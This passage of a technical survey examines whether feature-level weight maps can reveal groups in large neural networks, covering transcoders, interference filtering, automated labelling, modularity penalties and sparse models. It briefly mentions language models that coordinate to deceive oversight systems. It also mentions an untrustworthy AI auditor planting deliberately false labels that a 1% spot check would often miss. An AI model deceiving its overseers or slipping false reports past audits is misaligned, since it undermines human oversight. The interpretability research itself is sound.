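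*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma et al., 2026) also builds a separate circuit for each image, using transcoders. In the circuit for an icon that means "angry", colours and simple shapes come first, then objects such as fire, then the abstract concept. Each link is the earlier feature's activation times the later feature's gradient, so it describes what happened for that icon. Two features that the model connects strongly would have no link if the icon activated neither of them.

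## What stands in the way in very large models?

The table of connections between InceptionV1's first two convolutional layers has 4,096 entries. A similar table for a large model would need learned features instead of neurons, which are far fewer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) learned up to 10 million features from a research language model with 18 layers, and up to 30 million from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. Two lists of 10 million features have 10¹⁴ possible connections between them, about 24 billion times as many as the InceptionV1 table.

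### Storing, decomposing and labelling the connections

Storing 10¹⁴ virtual weights at two bytes each would take 200 terabytes. But a computer can calculate each one when needed, because it is the product of the direction that the earlier feature writes and the direction that the later feature reads. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the directions for all 20 million features take up about 164 gigabytes.

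Calculating the whole table once would take about 8 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that learning 2 million features from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, takes 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 210 hours on one H100 graphics processor. At that speed, calculating the table would take about half an hour.

An SVD is feasible too. The signed table has at most 4,096 non-zero singular values, because every entry comes from directions with 4,096 numbers, and one can compute those values from the two lists of directions alone. This shortcut doesn't work for the table of absolute values, which can have more non-zero singular values than the signed table. In the earlier example of three features in two neurons, it has three instead of two. But one can still find its leading singular vectors by repeatedly multiplying the table by a vector, and 50 such passes would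 take about a day on one processor.

Interpreting the result is much harder. At one minute per feature, labelling 10 million features by hand would take one person about 80 working years. Looking at each connection for one second would take more than 3 million years.

In their note on interference weights, Olah and colleagues consider it intractable to test every connection in a large model by removing it and checking whether the model's error rises. They also worry that researchers will ultimately need billions of features. With a billion features in each of two adjacent layers, there would be 10¹⁸ connections between them.

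### Layers that add to a shared sum

Large language models and many vision models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into pieces, which are words or parts of words for text and square patches for images. It keeps a list of numbers for each piece, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to that list:

x[ℓ+1] = x[ℓ] + attention output + MLP output.

Attention moves information between pieces. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that works on each piece separately.

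Each layer adds its output to a running sum, where it stays unless a later layer cancels it, so a feature from layer 2 can feed a feature in layer 17 directly. An 18-layer model has 153 pairs of layers, but only 17 of them are neighbours, so a map of the neighbouring pairs would leave out most of the possible connections. Spectral clustering could include the other pairs, since its graph can have an edge between any two features. An SVD of one table at a time would have to treat each pair of layers separately.

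The shared sum also leads to repeated features. In many models, later layers write larger numbers into the residual stream, which makes older information relatively weaker unless some layer amplifies it. If researchers learn features from each layer separately, they find the same feature repeatedly. Ameisen and colleagues saw this when a model had to complete the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to". One path through the model was seven Copenhagen features in a row. A method that groups features by connection strength could easily put such a chain in its own group, which would not show how different features are related.

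### Connections that change with the input

A convolutional layer applies the same weights to every image. Attention doesn't, because how much one piece receives from another depends on what both contain. Each layer has several attention heads. If feature s is active at piece q, head h contributes

aₛ · α[p, q] · (dₛᵀ Wₕ eₜ)

to feature t at piece p. Here aₛ is the activation of s, and α[p, q] is the share of the head's attention that p gives to q, between 0 and 1. The part in brackets is a fixed virtual weight, with dₛ the direction that s writes, Wₕ the weights of the head and eₜ the direction that t reads.

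A full map of the fixed connections would therefore need a separate table for each head. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads would have 1,024 tables for single heads and about 508,000 more for chains of two heads in different layers. The tables would still omit α, and a large weight between two features has no effect if the head never attends from one to the other.

Transformers also rescale the residual stream before each part of a layer uses it. The divisor still depends on the current input after training, unlike in batch normalisation, so the strength of all connections into a layer changes from one input to the next.

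Ameisen and colleagues deal with this by studying one prompt at a time. They fix the attention shares and divisors at their values for that prompt, which makes features' effects on one another linear. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* uses a similar approach on GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and traces circuits that lead to an output or to a feature inside the model.

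Holding attention fixed can leave out the most important part of a computation. For example, when a text mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The resulting graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction but does not show why the model attended to that word. The model probably did so because the word followed an earlier "Aunt". Similarly, when the model answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph connects the letter of the correct option to the answer but omits how the model found that option.

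*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for explaining attention patterns through pairs of features and adding this information to the graphs. In each pair, one feature belongs to the piece that receives information and the other to the piece that provides it. A map of the whole model would need an additional table of these pairs for every head.

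Vision transformers have the same difficulty, with patches in place of words. A common design divides a 224 by 224 image into 196 patches, so each head can connect 38,416 ordered pairs of patches. A weight at a particular kernel offset in InceptionV1 always connects the same relative positions, but a snout feature in a vision transformer could feed a dog-head feature two patches away in one picture and six patches away in another. Heads that always attend to a neighbouring patch would behave more like a convolution, so a map based on weights might work better for them.

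### One table for all layers

Ameisen and colleagues restore a single table by using a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder imitates the MLP of one layer with a large list of sparse features. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Its activations and outputs are

a[ℓ] = JumpReLU(E[ℓ] · x[ℓ]),

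ŷ[ℓ] = Σ D[k→ℓ] · a[k], summed over all layers k up to ℓ.

E[ℓ] contains the encoder directions at layer ℓ, and D[k→ℓ] contains the decoder directions through which the features of layer k write to layer ℓ. JumpReLU keeps a number if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training brings each ŷ[ℓ] close to the output of the real MLP, and a penalty keeps most features inactive.

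The virtual weight between features s and t adds up everything that s writes before the layer where t reads:

V[s, t] = (dₛ[ℓₛ] + ... + dₛ[ℓₜ − 1]) · eₜ.

For example, suppose feature s is in layer 2 and feature t is in layer 5. If s writes 0.3 in the direction of t in layer 2, 0.5 in layer 3 and −0.1 in layer 4, the virtual weight is the sum, 0.7. Every pair of features in different layers has one virtual weight, however far apart the layers are. The cross-layer features also merge most of the repeated copies. For an analogy about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for transcoders trained on each layer separately.

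More importantly, the transcoder may not work in the same way as the model. When the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model replaced all of that model's MLPs, the most likely next word stayed the same on about half of the test prompts. This is a hard test, because the prompts excluded words that the model predicted with more than 80% confidence. The normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A map of either transcoder would leave out whatever that transcoder fails to reconstruct.

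Ameisen and colleagues also changed features in the 18-layer model and compared the effects with those in a version based on the transcoder. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over further layers. Merging copies can also introduce an error. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer features for Copenhagen and Denmark appear to reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer features skip these steps, so their connections would not show this reinforcement even if the model uses it.

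### What interference does to the table

On one prompt, the direct effect of feature s on feature t is the activation aₛ times the virtual weight V[s, t], which is zero whenever s is inactive. Graphs for single prompts therefore leave out most interference weights. A table for all inputs includes them, so it can show a large virtual weight between two features that are never active together.

Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature in the 18-layer model that makes it output the name of a game. Many of its largest virtual weights connect it to features with no clear relation to games. To filter such connections, they multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how active the features are together. Their first version, expected residual attribution (ERA), averages the direct effect over many inputs, counting only inputs where the target feature is active. They then give more weight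 to inputs where the target is strongly active, because weak activations often have several meanings. The result is target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

TWERA[s, t] = V[s, t] · mean(aₛ · aₜ) / mean(aₜ).

The fraction is the source's average activation, weighted by the target's activation. An invented example with four sources for one target shows what the filter does.

| Source | Virtual weight | Weighted average activation of source | TWERA |
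|---|---|---|---|
| Never active with the target | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Often active with the target | 0.5 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Very strongly active with the target | 0.05 | 40 | 2 |
| Turns the target off | −3 | 0 | 0 |

TWERA correctly removes the large weight from the source that is never active at the same time as the target. For the game feature, many more of the leading connections made sense with TWERA. But the source with a virtual weight of only 0.05 comes first in the table because its activation is high. In the 18-layer model, many extremely small virtual weights also had high TWERA values, so TWERA changes the ranking far more than removing interference alone would.

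The last row is a particular problem for finding groups. A source that always turns off its target is never active at the same time as that target, so TWERA removes the connection. In InceptionV1, TWERA would weaken or remove the inhibition from colour channels that defines the black-and-white detector in mixed3a.

To see how common unused connections are, Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 features from the 18-layer model that are active on arithmetic prompts. They compared the features' virtual weights with how often each connected pair was active together in about 150 million words or parts of words. Most connections were small, and in many size ranges only a few per cent linked features that were ever active together. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion were unused.

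This suggests interference but doesn't prove it, because a larger sample might include cases where the connections matter. How likely that is depends on how common the features are. In the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, about 88 of 10 million features are active at a time, so an average feature would be active about 1,300 times in the sample. If such a feature had a strong excitatory connection, its target should be active at least some of those times. If a feature is active only once or twice, an inactive target is much weaker evidence of interference.

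Olah and colleagues tested several filters for finding the useful weights in toy models, including raw size, average effect, target-weighted effect and how often a weight has any effect. The filters were much more promising when judged by the total contribution of the weights they kept than by the number of useful weights they found. They also trained two copies of a toy model from different random starts and found that the useful weights were large in both, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. Comparing two copies could help filter the virtual weights of a real model, but it would require training the model twice and matching features between the copies.

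Another toy model has two sets of 100 features, and features from different sets are never active at the same time. The virtual weights between the two sets vary more than those within each set, and some are very large negative numbers. A map of absolute values could therefore show the strongest connections between the two sets it should separate.

### Connections within one narrow task

Ameisen and colleagues had more success with raw virtual weights when they studied only features active on addition problems. They used 10,000 prompts covering every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99, and kept the features active on at least 10 prompts. The map for the 18-layer model has 2,931 features, so there can be at most 4.3 million connections between them.

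Most connections between these features made sense. Some features detect one of the numbers being added, for example any number ending in 6. They feed into features for combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9, which feed into features for sums ending in 5. A separate set of features estimates the size of the sum. Both models combine this estimate with the last digit to get the answer.

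This is the closest result to a weight-based map of groups in these large language models. However, the researchers selected the features by running the model on one task and sorted them into types by hand, based on the inputs that activate them. Features for addition also have far fewer possible meanings than features for ordinary text. For vision, one could try the same method on features that are active on artificial curves of every orientation and radius, where the expected families are known.

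Outside arithmetic, Ameisen and colleagues found most fixed connections between features hard to understand. One exception was a feature for harmful requests in Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose inputs include features for different kinds of harm.

### How many weights remain after filtering?

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* measures interference more directly. The language model it studies has only one layer and 2.9 million parameters, so researchers can calculate every virtual weight and test many of them. They combined the language model's words, positions, output scores and 4,096 transcoder features into a model with about 331 million virtual weights.

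The study measures two properties of a weight. Its helpfulness is the average rise in the model's error when researchers remove it. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much it changes the predictions, whether for better or worse:

effectiveness = ½ · mean(Varₚ(a)),

where a lists the amounts that the weight adds to the scores of all possible next words, and the variance uses the predicted probabilities p. Suppose there are two possible words, and a weight adds 1 to the score of one of them. If both have a probability of 0.5, the effectiveness is 0.125. If the affected word has a probability of only 0.001, it is about 0.0005. A large weight can thus have little effect because other connections already make the word very unlikely.

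For example, the largest direct weight from "IN" leads to "utions". "INutions" never appears in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse. It is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". But size isn't always misleading, since the largest weights of a feature for Chinese text lead to the characters one would expect.

The most effective weights in the whole model were helpful, but the moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful. The next table shows how many weights would remain under different criteria. The model's error at the end of training was about 3.33 nats.

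| Criterion | Share of virtual weights kept | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all | 100% | 331 million |
| Remove the least effective, error rises by about 0.01 | 30% | 99 million |
| Remove the least effective, error rises by about 0.07 | 15% | 50 million |
| Keep 99% of the total helpfulness | 13.6% | 45 million |
| Keep 90% of the total helpfulness | 2.43% | 8 million |

The last two rows are estimates from a sample of 7,765 weights tested one at a time, and removing many weights together could have different effects. Even the strictest criterion leaves more than twice as many weights as the original model has parameters. About 48% of the sampled weights were helpful on average, so interference isn't the only reason the table is hard to read. The study concludes that the model is still dense when expressed in these features, and that a better choice of features is more promising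 than a better filter.

A dense table may still work for grouping, because the clustering methods in earlier sections look for overall patterns and do not need most connections to be zero. The one-layer study has all the virtual weights needed to test whether its words or features form groups, but it doesn't run that test. One of its features, which responds to line breaks in computer code, suggests a difficulty. The feature's largest positive weights come from position in the text, through both the direct path and attention, but the two paths almost cancel, leaving a nearly constant input. A table of absolute weights that included both paths would count position as a major input twice, even though position has little influence on when the feature is active.

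The measurements are also hard to extend to very large models. Measuring effectiveness required more than 500 million words or parts of words, and helpfulness took too much computation to measure for every weight, even in this tiny model. The results come from language models, so the share of interference in a large vision transformer could be higher or lower.

### Reading labels from transcoder weights

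*Circuit Insights* uses only the largest connections to label features automatically. Its WeightLens method works through a language model from the first layer to the last. For each feature, it lists the vocabulary words with an unusually strong direct connection to that feature. It then finds earlier features with unusually large virtual weights to the feature and adds the words from their labels. Finally, it runs the model on each word alone and keeps only the words that activate the feature.

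WeightLens treats a connection between features as unusual if it is at least three standard deviations above the average. If the weights followed a bell curve, about 22 of 16,384 unrelated earlier features would pass this threshold by chance. With 10 million features, about 13,500 would pass. The method therefore depends on its last step, so it still needs to run the model, although it needs no dataset of texts.

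A feature for the word "all" in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B shows why both kinds of connection are useful. The vocabulary words with the strongest direct connections to it are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", but none of them activates it. It also has a very strong connection from a feature in layer 18 that responds to "all". That connection also appears in a graph for an actual prompt, so the weight reflects something the model does.

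The validation step can also reject useful connections. For example, one feature in layer 3 responds to code that draws plots and has a strong connection from a feature for words like "plots". Those words don't activate it without the surrounding code, so WeightLens discards them and keeps only the word "receptor", which activates the feature but describes it incompletely.

The method found validated labels for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. In the two newer models, it worked less well in the middle layers, where many features depend on context. A language model rated its descriptions of about 250 features per layer of Gemma 2 2B as at least as good overall as those from methods that use activating texts. The ratings were usually higher for clarity, but the descriptions were more often judged to miss some of the inputs that activate a feature.

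WeightLens would be harder to use on a vision transformer. In a language model, the first features connect directly to words, whose meanings can be used to label later features. In a vision transformer, they connect to pixel values instead. Researchers could label these first features by displaying their weights as small pictures, as they do for conv2d0, but the model has no input vocabulary with entries for a snout or a wheel.

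*Circuit Insights* has a second method, CircuitLens, for features that depend on context. It collects 100 texts that activate a feature and lists the earlier features and attention heads that contribute in each text. It then groups texts with similar lists and has a language model describe each group. The similarity of two lists is the number of items they share divided by the number of distinct items across the two lists, so {A, B, C} and {B, C, D} have a similarity of 0.5. In Gemma 2 2B, features averaged 1.05 groups in the first layer and 4.5 in layer 7.

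These groups separate the different meanings of one feature but don't sort features into families, though *Circuit Insights* suggests clustering features automatically as future work. The method is also slow for large numbers of features. Analysing the inputs of 1,000 features takes about 8 hours on an A100 graphics processor, and analysing their effects on the next 15 words adds about 12. At that rate, 10 million features would take 200,000 hours, and a larger model would need more time per feature.

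### Can organisation or automation make the numbers manageable?

Olah hopes the number of features will matter less because features are organised. He compares a large model to a database that has many entries but can be understood because it is structured. He points to language-model neurons that each seem to respond to a particular word in a particular language. Suppose a model has features for 1,000 words in each of 50 languages. These 50,000 features have 2.5 billion possible connections to a similar set in a later layer. But if the strength of a connection depends only on whether the word is the same and whether the language is the same, four numbers describe all the connections.

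The families in InceptionV1 support this hope, especially those whose weights depend mainly on a difference in orientation or hue. Olah acknowledges that superposition has made similar structures much harder to find in language models. Learned features introduce a new problem, because a larger list often splits one feature into several narrower ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and individual features became less general as the list grew. They had to group related features by hand, which a weight-based map is supposed to automate.

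The narrower features could still be useful for a map. If all the features for "during" have similar connections, they should end up in the same group, and the group could represent the general concept better than any of its members. If they connect to different features because they serve different contexts, they could end up in different groups. No published result shows which happens more often.

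Olah's other proposal is to use AI to automate interpretability. He thinks this may ultimately be necessary, since interpretability research could then improve at the same pace as AI. But he would prefer an analysis that people can follow, and compares automated interpretability with the computer proof of the four-colour theorem, which no human can check in full. He also worries about relying on AI to audit AI safety, because the auditing model may be untrustworthy. Workarounds for this problem could make interpretability fail in the same situations as other safety methods.

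*Circuit Insights* similarly objects that current labelling methods explain one black box with another. Their results depend on the prompt, the dataset and the explaining model's training. The paper also cites research on language models that coordinate to deceive oversight systems. WeightLens labels some features without an explaining model, but the study uses language models to judge the labels, so some dependence on them remains.

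A more radical form of automation would have a language model read the weights directly. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) studies this by giving a language model a network's weights as text, without letting it run the network. The 4,096 weights between InceptionV1's first two layers could fit in such a text, but a table with 10¹⁴ entries would be too long, so a person or another program would first have to choose which parts to show.

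People also mislabel features. When Ameisen and colleagues labelled the addition features from example texts, they thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, but it was actually for numbers ending in 6 and 9. They found the error because they could test every possible sum. Ordinary text has no complete list of inputs to test, so a plausible but wrong label can go unnoticed.

Olah suggests a compromise in which AI speeds up the research and people verify the important parts. Checking a random 1% of 10 million labels for one minute each would take about 1,700 hours, which is feasible and would give a good estimate of the overall error rate. The check would be much less effective at catching a few deliberately false labels. If there were 100, the sample would contain none of them about 37% of the time.

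## Can a network be trained or decomposed so that its weights show the groups?

The methods described so far take a trained network as it is, even if superposition and many small weights obscure its groups. Other researchers try to make the weights easier to read. Some change the training to reward separate groups or to allow only a few non-zero weights. Others split the weights of an already trained network into simpler parts.

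If the training changes, any groups that appear are harder to interpret, because ordinary training might produce the same groups less clearly or the new method might have created them. Groups that the method created can still make the new network easier to understand, but they are not evidence of how InceptionV1 organises its features.

### Rewarding a low n-cut

Filan and colleagues tried two ways of making networks divide more cleanly. The first adds a penalty to the training error that pushes down the k-th smallest eigenvalue of the normalised Laplacian. An extended form of the Cheeger inequality relates this eigenvalue to how well a graph divides into k groups, so reducing it should lower the n-cut.

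Gradient descent can do this because the derivative of an eigenvalue is simple. For a symmetric version of the Laplacian, S, with an eigenvector u of length 1,

∂λ/∂S[i, j] = u[i] · u[j].

Ignoring changes in the neurons' degrees, the eigenvalue falls when training weakens a connection between neurons whose entries in u have opposite signs, or strengthens one between neurons whose entries have the same sign. The penalty therefore reinforces whatever slight division already exists in the weights, which may come from the data or from the random starting weights.

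In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes the graph but not the network's output. Training could therefore lower the eigenvalue just by rescaling neurons. Filan and colleagues prevent this by scaling the incoming weights and bias of every hidden neuron to the same overall size and adjusting its outgoing weights to compensate.

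They tested the penalty on small fully connected networks with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, using MNIST digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels as input. The penalty applied to the second, third and fourth eigenvalues, and they trained ten networks with it and ten without.

| Training | Pruned | n-cut | Mean n-cut of shuffles | Networks that beat all 50 shuffles | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
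| Ordinary | no | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| Ordinary | yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| With penalty | no | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| With penalty | yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

The penalty lowered the n-cut with and without pruning, but without pruning it lowered the n-cut of the shuffled networks more. Much of the improvement without pruning must therefore come from changes in the sizes of the weights, which shuffling preserves, and not from which neurons connect to which. With pruning, the trained networks more often had a lower n-cut than their shuffled versions, but test accuracy was 3.8 percentage points lower than without the penalty. Filan and colleagues used only small networks because computing eigenvalues took a lot of computation, though they later found that most of it was due to a coding problem.

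Their other method changes only the starting weights. They randomly give each hidden neuron one of c tags, then multiply each weight by a number β below 1 if it connects neurons with different tags, or by 1 + (1 − β)(c − 1) if it connects neurons with the same tag. With 10 tags and β = 0.6, these factors are 0.6 and 4.6. This raises the share of connection strength between neurons with the same tag from about 10% to about 46%, without changing the average size of the weights.

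In fully connected networks, the tagged networks kept their head start after training. On MNIST without pruning, their mean n-cut was 8.72, compared with 10.07 for their shuffles. Ordinary networks of the same design scored 10.02, compared with 10.17 for their shuffles. With pruning, the tagged networks' mean fell to 5.75, compared with 9.20 for their shuffles. All 20 tagged networks trained on digits or clothing had a lower n-cut than every one of their shuffles, and their mean test accuracy was within about 0.1 percentage points of that of ordinary networks.

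Convolutional networks hardly responded. The ten small ones without pruning all beat their shuffles, but only by about 1%, and none beat them after pruning. None of the VGGs trained on CIFAR-10 beat all its shuffles, with or without pruning. Part of the contrast may come from weaker grouping at the start, since Filan and colleagues set β to 0.8 for these networks, and that value puts only about 28% of the connection strength between channels with the same tag.

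The tags are assigned at random before training, so the extra separation isn't evidence of a division that ordinary training produces. The features that neurons learn may still divide naturally between the tags, as they do between AlexNet's two branches. Testing this would require comparing the features of neurons with different tags.

### Penalising connections between preset groups

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, use a simpler penalty. They divide the neurons on both sides of a weight matrix into k groups, pair the groups up, and measure how much of the squared weight lies within the pairs:

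C = Σ W[i, j]² (i and j in the same group) / Σ W[i, j]² (all i and j).

C is about 1/k when there are k equal groups and the weights are unrelated to them, and 1 when the groups are completely separate. Training minimises the usual error minus λ · C, where λ determines how strongly training favours separation.

C squares the weights, which makes groups look cleaner than they do in the n-cut. In the earlier table of colour and black-and-white channels, 83% of the connection strength lies within the groups, but C is 0.96. This is because squaring shrinks the small cross-connections much more than the large weights. C and the n-cut therefore can't be compared directly.

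Golechha and colleagues first measured ordinary networks, using spectral clustering to choose the groups. On CIFAR-10, two groups gave a C of about 0.6, where chance would give 0.5. They then trained networks with the penalty, usually with four groups. Choosing these groups by clustering gave slightly better starting values, but the advantage disappeared during training, so they cut each layer into four equal blocks of consecutive neurons. Since the order of the neurons carries no information, this amounts to assigning them at random.

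Training adapts well to these arbitrary groups on a simple task. A one-layer transformer learned modular addition (adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number) perfectly, even though every part of it ended up completely divided. A high C after such training therefore shows how freely a network can rearrange its features, not that the task has four natural parts.

The penalty also didn't make the groups specialise more than usual. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, Golechha and colleagues switched groups off one at a time, or left only one on. One group was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks. Another recognised ships well and also helped with aeroplanes and birds, perhaps because all three have a pointed front. But the blocks of a network trained without the penalty specialised in classes too.

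The clearest benefit was smaller circuits. For each CIFAR-10 class, they repeatedly removed connections that didn't contribute and counted the parameters left. Without the penalty, these circuits had 61% more parameters on average, and the results for MNIST were similar. The penalty applies to only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters, all of them connections between groups. Setting these connections to zero would remove less than 0.4% of the network, so the rest must have reorganised as well.

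The results for language models were less encouraging. Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of small open models, on Wikipedia text, and a version of Google's Gemma with about a billion parameters on chemistry questions. With the penalty separating GPT-2's groups, about 80% of the samples had no single group that could predict the right answer, a much worse result than without the penalty. Gemma's groups didn't specialise in kinds of chemistry question with or without the penalty, and the penalty made its answers worse.

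They conclude that the separated groups don't bring the expected gains in interpretability. Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024) reached a more hopeful conclusion in an earlier paper, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability*. Golechha has since withdrawn a later version of that paper.

Separation may also leave a layer with less room for superposition. Golechha and colleagues base this argument on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that n neurons have room for about exp(ε²n/8) directions that are perpendicular to within a tolerance ε. With 1,024 neurons and ε = 0.5, that is about 8 × 10¹³ directions. If the neurons are split into four groups of 256 and each feature has to stay within one group, the guaranteed total falls to about 12,000. Less superposition would make the features easier to find with a sparse autoencoder, but it would also limit what the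 network can represent.

A penalty can encourage groups to form without specifying them in advance. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) suggest that artificial networks lack the modularity of brains because swapping neurons within a layer changes neither the training error nor the usual penalties. Their method gives each neuron a position and penalises long connections, so neurons that work together tend to end up near each other. On many simple tasks, it produced networks with recognisable modules. The task has more influence on which neurons form a group than it would if the groups were specified in advance, although the pressure towards local groups still comes from the penalty.

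### Training with very few connections

A network with very few weights might be readable without any penalty on groups. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code, and after each training step they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually lowered the number. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is non-zero, so a neuron with 2,000 possible inputs has two on average. They also limited the activations at each point in the network to about one in four non-zero.

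They measured interpretability by the size of the circuit that a model needs for a simple task. Each of their 20 tasks offers a choice between two continuations of a program, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels that keeps the error at or below a chosen level when everything else is fixed at its average activation. The score is the number of non-zero weights connecting the neurons and channels in that set, averaged over the tasks.

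The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model with comparable overall error. Removing only the few parts of a circuit severely reduced performance on the task, so the model depends on them.

The circuit for closing a string has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects quotation marks and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second's to the end of the string, where it determines which mark closes the string.

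Gao and colleagues hope to find such circuits by inspecting the connections directly, without a task to guide the search. This looks feasible for the quotation-mark circuit, whose four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, 9 of which belong to the circuit. For a circuit that counts nested brackets, the main components have 283 connections, and some components left out of the simplified description have another 1,217. They think tracing this circuit without examples of the task would be difficult.

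Having few connections also doesn't guarantee separate groups. Suppose each of 64 channels keeps three connections to randomly chosen channels among 64 in the next layer. Nearly all the channels would still be linked in a single network with no clear place to divide it. Consistent with this, pruning 90% of the weights in Filan and colleagues' convolutional networks usually failed to make them divide better than shuffled versions of the same networks. Gao and colleagues separate circuits by task and don't test whether the whole network falls into groups. Some concepts in their models also remain spread over several neurons that have other functions.

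Individual weights seem more meaningful in weight-sparse models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in these models can be interpreted one at a time, which isn't true of dense models. This would reduce the problem of interference in a map of groups, because a large weight would more often stand for a connection that the model uses.

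Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed size, making a model sparser makes it easier to interpret but less capable. A wider model with the same number of non-zero weights is better in both respects, but Gao and colleagues have found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights and keep the circuits readable. They don't expect sparse models to match the most capable models.

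A sparse model is also a different network from the dense one that people want to understand. There are some signs that the two work alike, such as that mostly the same words are hard for both. The bracket circuit averages a signal over the whole preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model omit a closing bracket. The sparse model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. But different connections could produce the same mistake in the two kinds of model.

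Gao and colleagues therefore also train a sparse model together with an existing dense one. At each layer, a small module called a bridge converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. Training adjusts the sparse model and the bridges so that a mixture of layers from the two models behaves like the dense model.

They tested this by changing a channel in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark, and using the bridge to carry the change over to the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to write the other type of mark. A similar change to a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results link single channels of the sparse model to patterns of activity in the dense one. However, the sparse model had been trained to match the dense one, and the results don't show that the dense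 model's weights contain the same groups.

### Splitting finished weights into parts

Parameter decomposition leaves the trained network unchanged. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) describes the aim as writing the network's complete list of weights, θ, as a sum of parts:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + ... + P_C.

Each part is a list of changes to the weights, so it can involve many neurons and several layers. For any one input, removing all but a few parts should barely change the output. If so, each part is a candidate for one of the mechanisms the network uses.

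In this original form, every part has as many weights as the network, so a hundred parts of a model with 67 million weights would contain 6.7 billion numbers. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, call the original method impractical because it requires too much computation and is sensitive to its settings. Their replacement worked on slightly larger toy models and was better at recovering known mechanisms.

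It splits each weight matrix into subcomponents, each of which is the outer product of two lists of numbers:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + ...

The terms of an SVD have the same form. But an SVD can have no more terms than the matrix has rows or columns, and its patterns must be at right angles to each other. Parameter decomposition has neither restriction, and it chooses the terms by their effect on the network's output.

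The earlier example of three features in two neurons shows why parameter decomposition could help. In that example, W is 1.5 times the identity matrix, and an SVD returns two patterns, for instance one for each neuron. Parameter decomposition can instead return the three outer products d₁d₁ᵀ, d₂d₂ᵀ and d₃d₃ᵀ, one for each feature.

However, requiring few parts per input isn't enough to get this result. Suppose only one feature is active at a time, and all that matters is which later feature is active after its ReLU. Feature 1 needs only the pattern for neuron 1. Feature 2 drives neuron 2 in the positive direction and feature 3 drives it in the negative direction, so each needs only the pattern for neuron 2. Every input therefore needs one part, whether there are two parts in total or three.

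Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found signs of such double use in some of their decompositions, and added a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of inputs that need a part. For a part that n inputs need, it is proportional to n · log₂(1 + n). If each feature is active on 100 inputs, the three-part solution costs

3 × 100 × log₂(101) ≈ 1,997,

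while the two-part solution costs

100 × log₂(101) + 200 × log₂(201) ≈ 2,196.

The penalty therefore favours one part per feature. This choice depends on the inputs as well as on W, so the method can distinguish networks that have the same weights but different features. For the same reason, parameter decomposition can't work from the weights alone.

Bushnaq and colleagues train a second network to score how much an input needs each subcomponent, from 0 to 1. They then weaken the unimportant subcomponents in many combinations and require the output to stay nearly the same. Some combinations are random, and others come from a search for the one that changes the output most. Removing all the unimportant subcomponents together would miss cases where their effects cancel. If one subcomponent adds 5 to a word's score and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing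 only one changes it, so both count as needed.

### What the parts look like in a language model

Earlier work had applied the previous version of the method to a single layer of GPT-2 Small. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed an entire small language model, with four layers and 67 million weights. They split its 24 main matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use after training. The model needs an average of 205 subcomponents at each position in a text, or about 2% of those in use.

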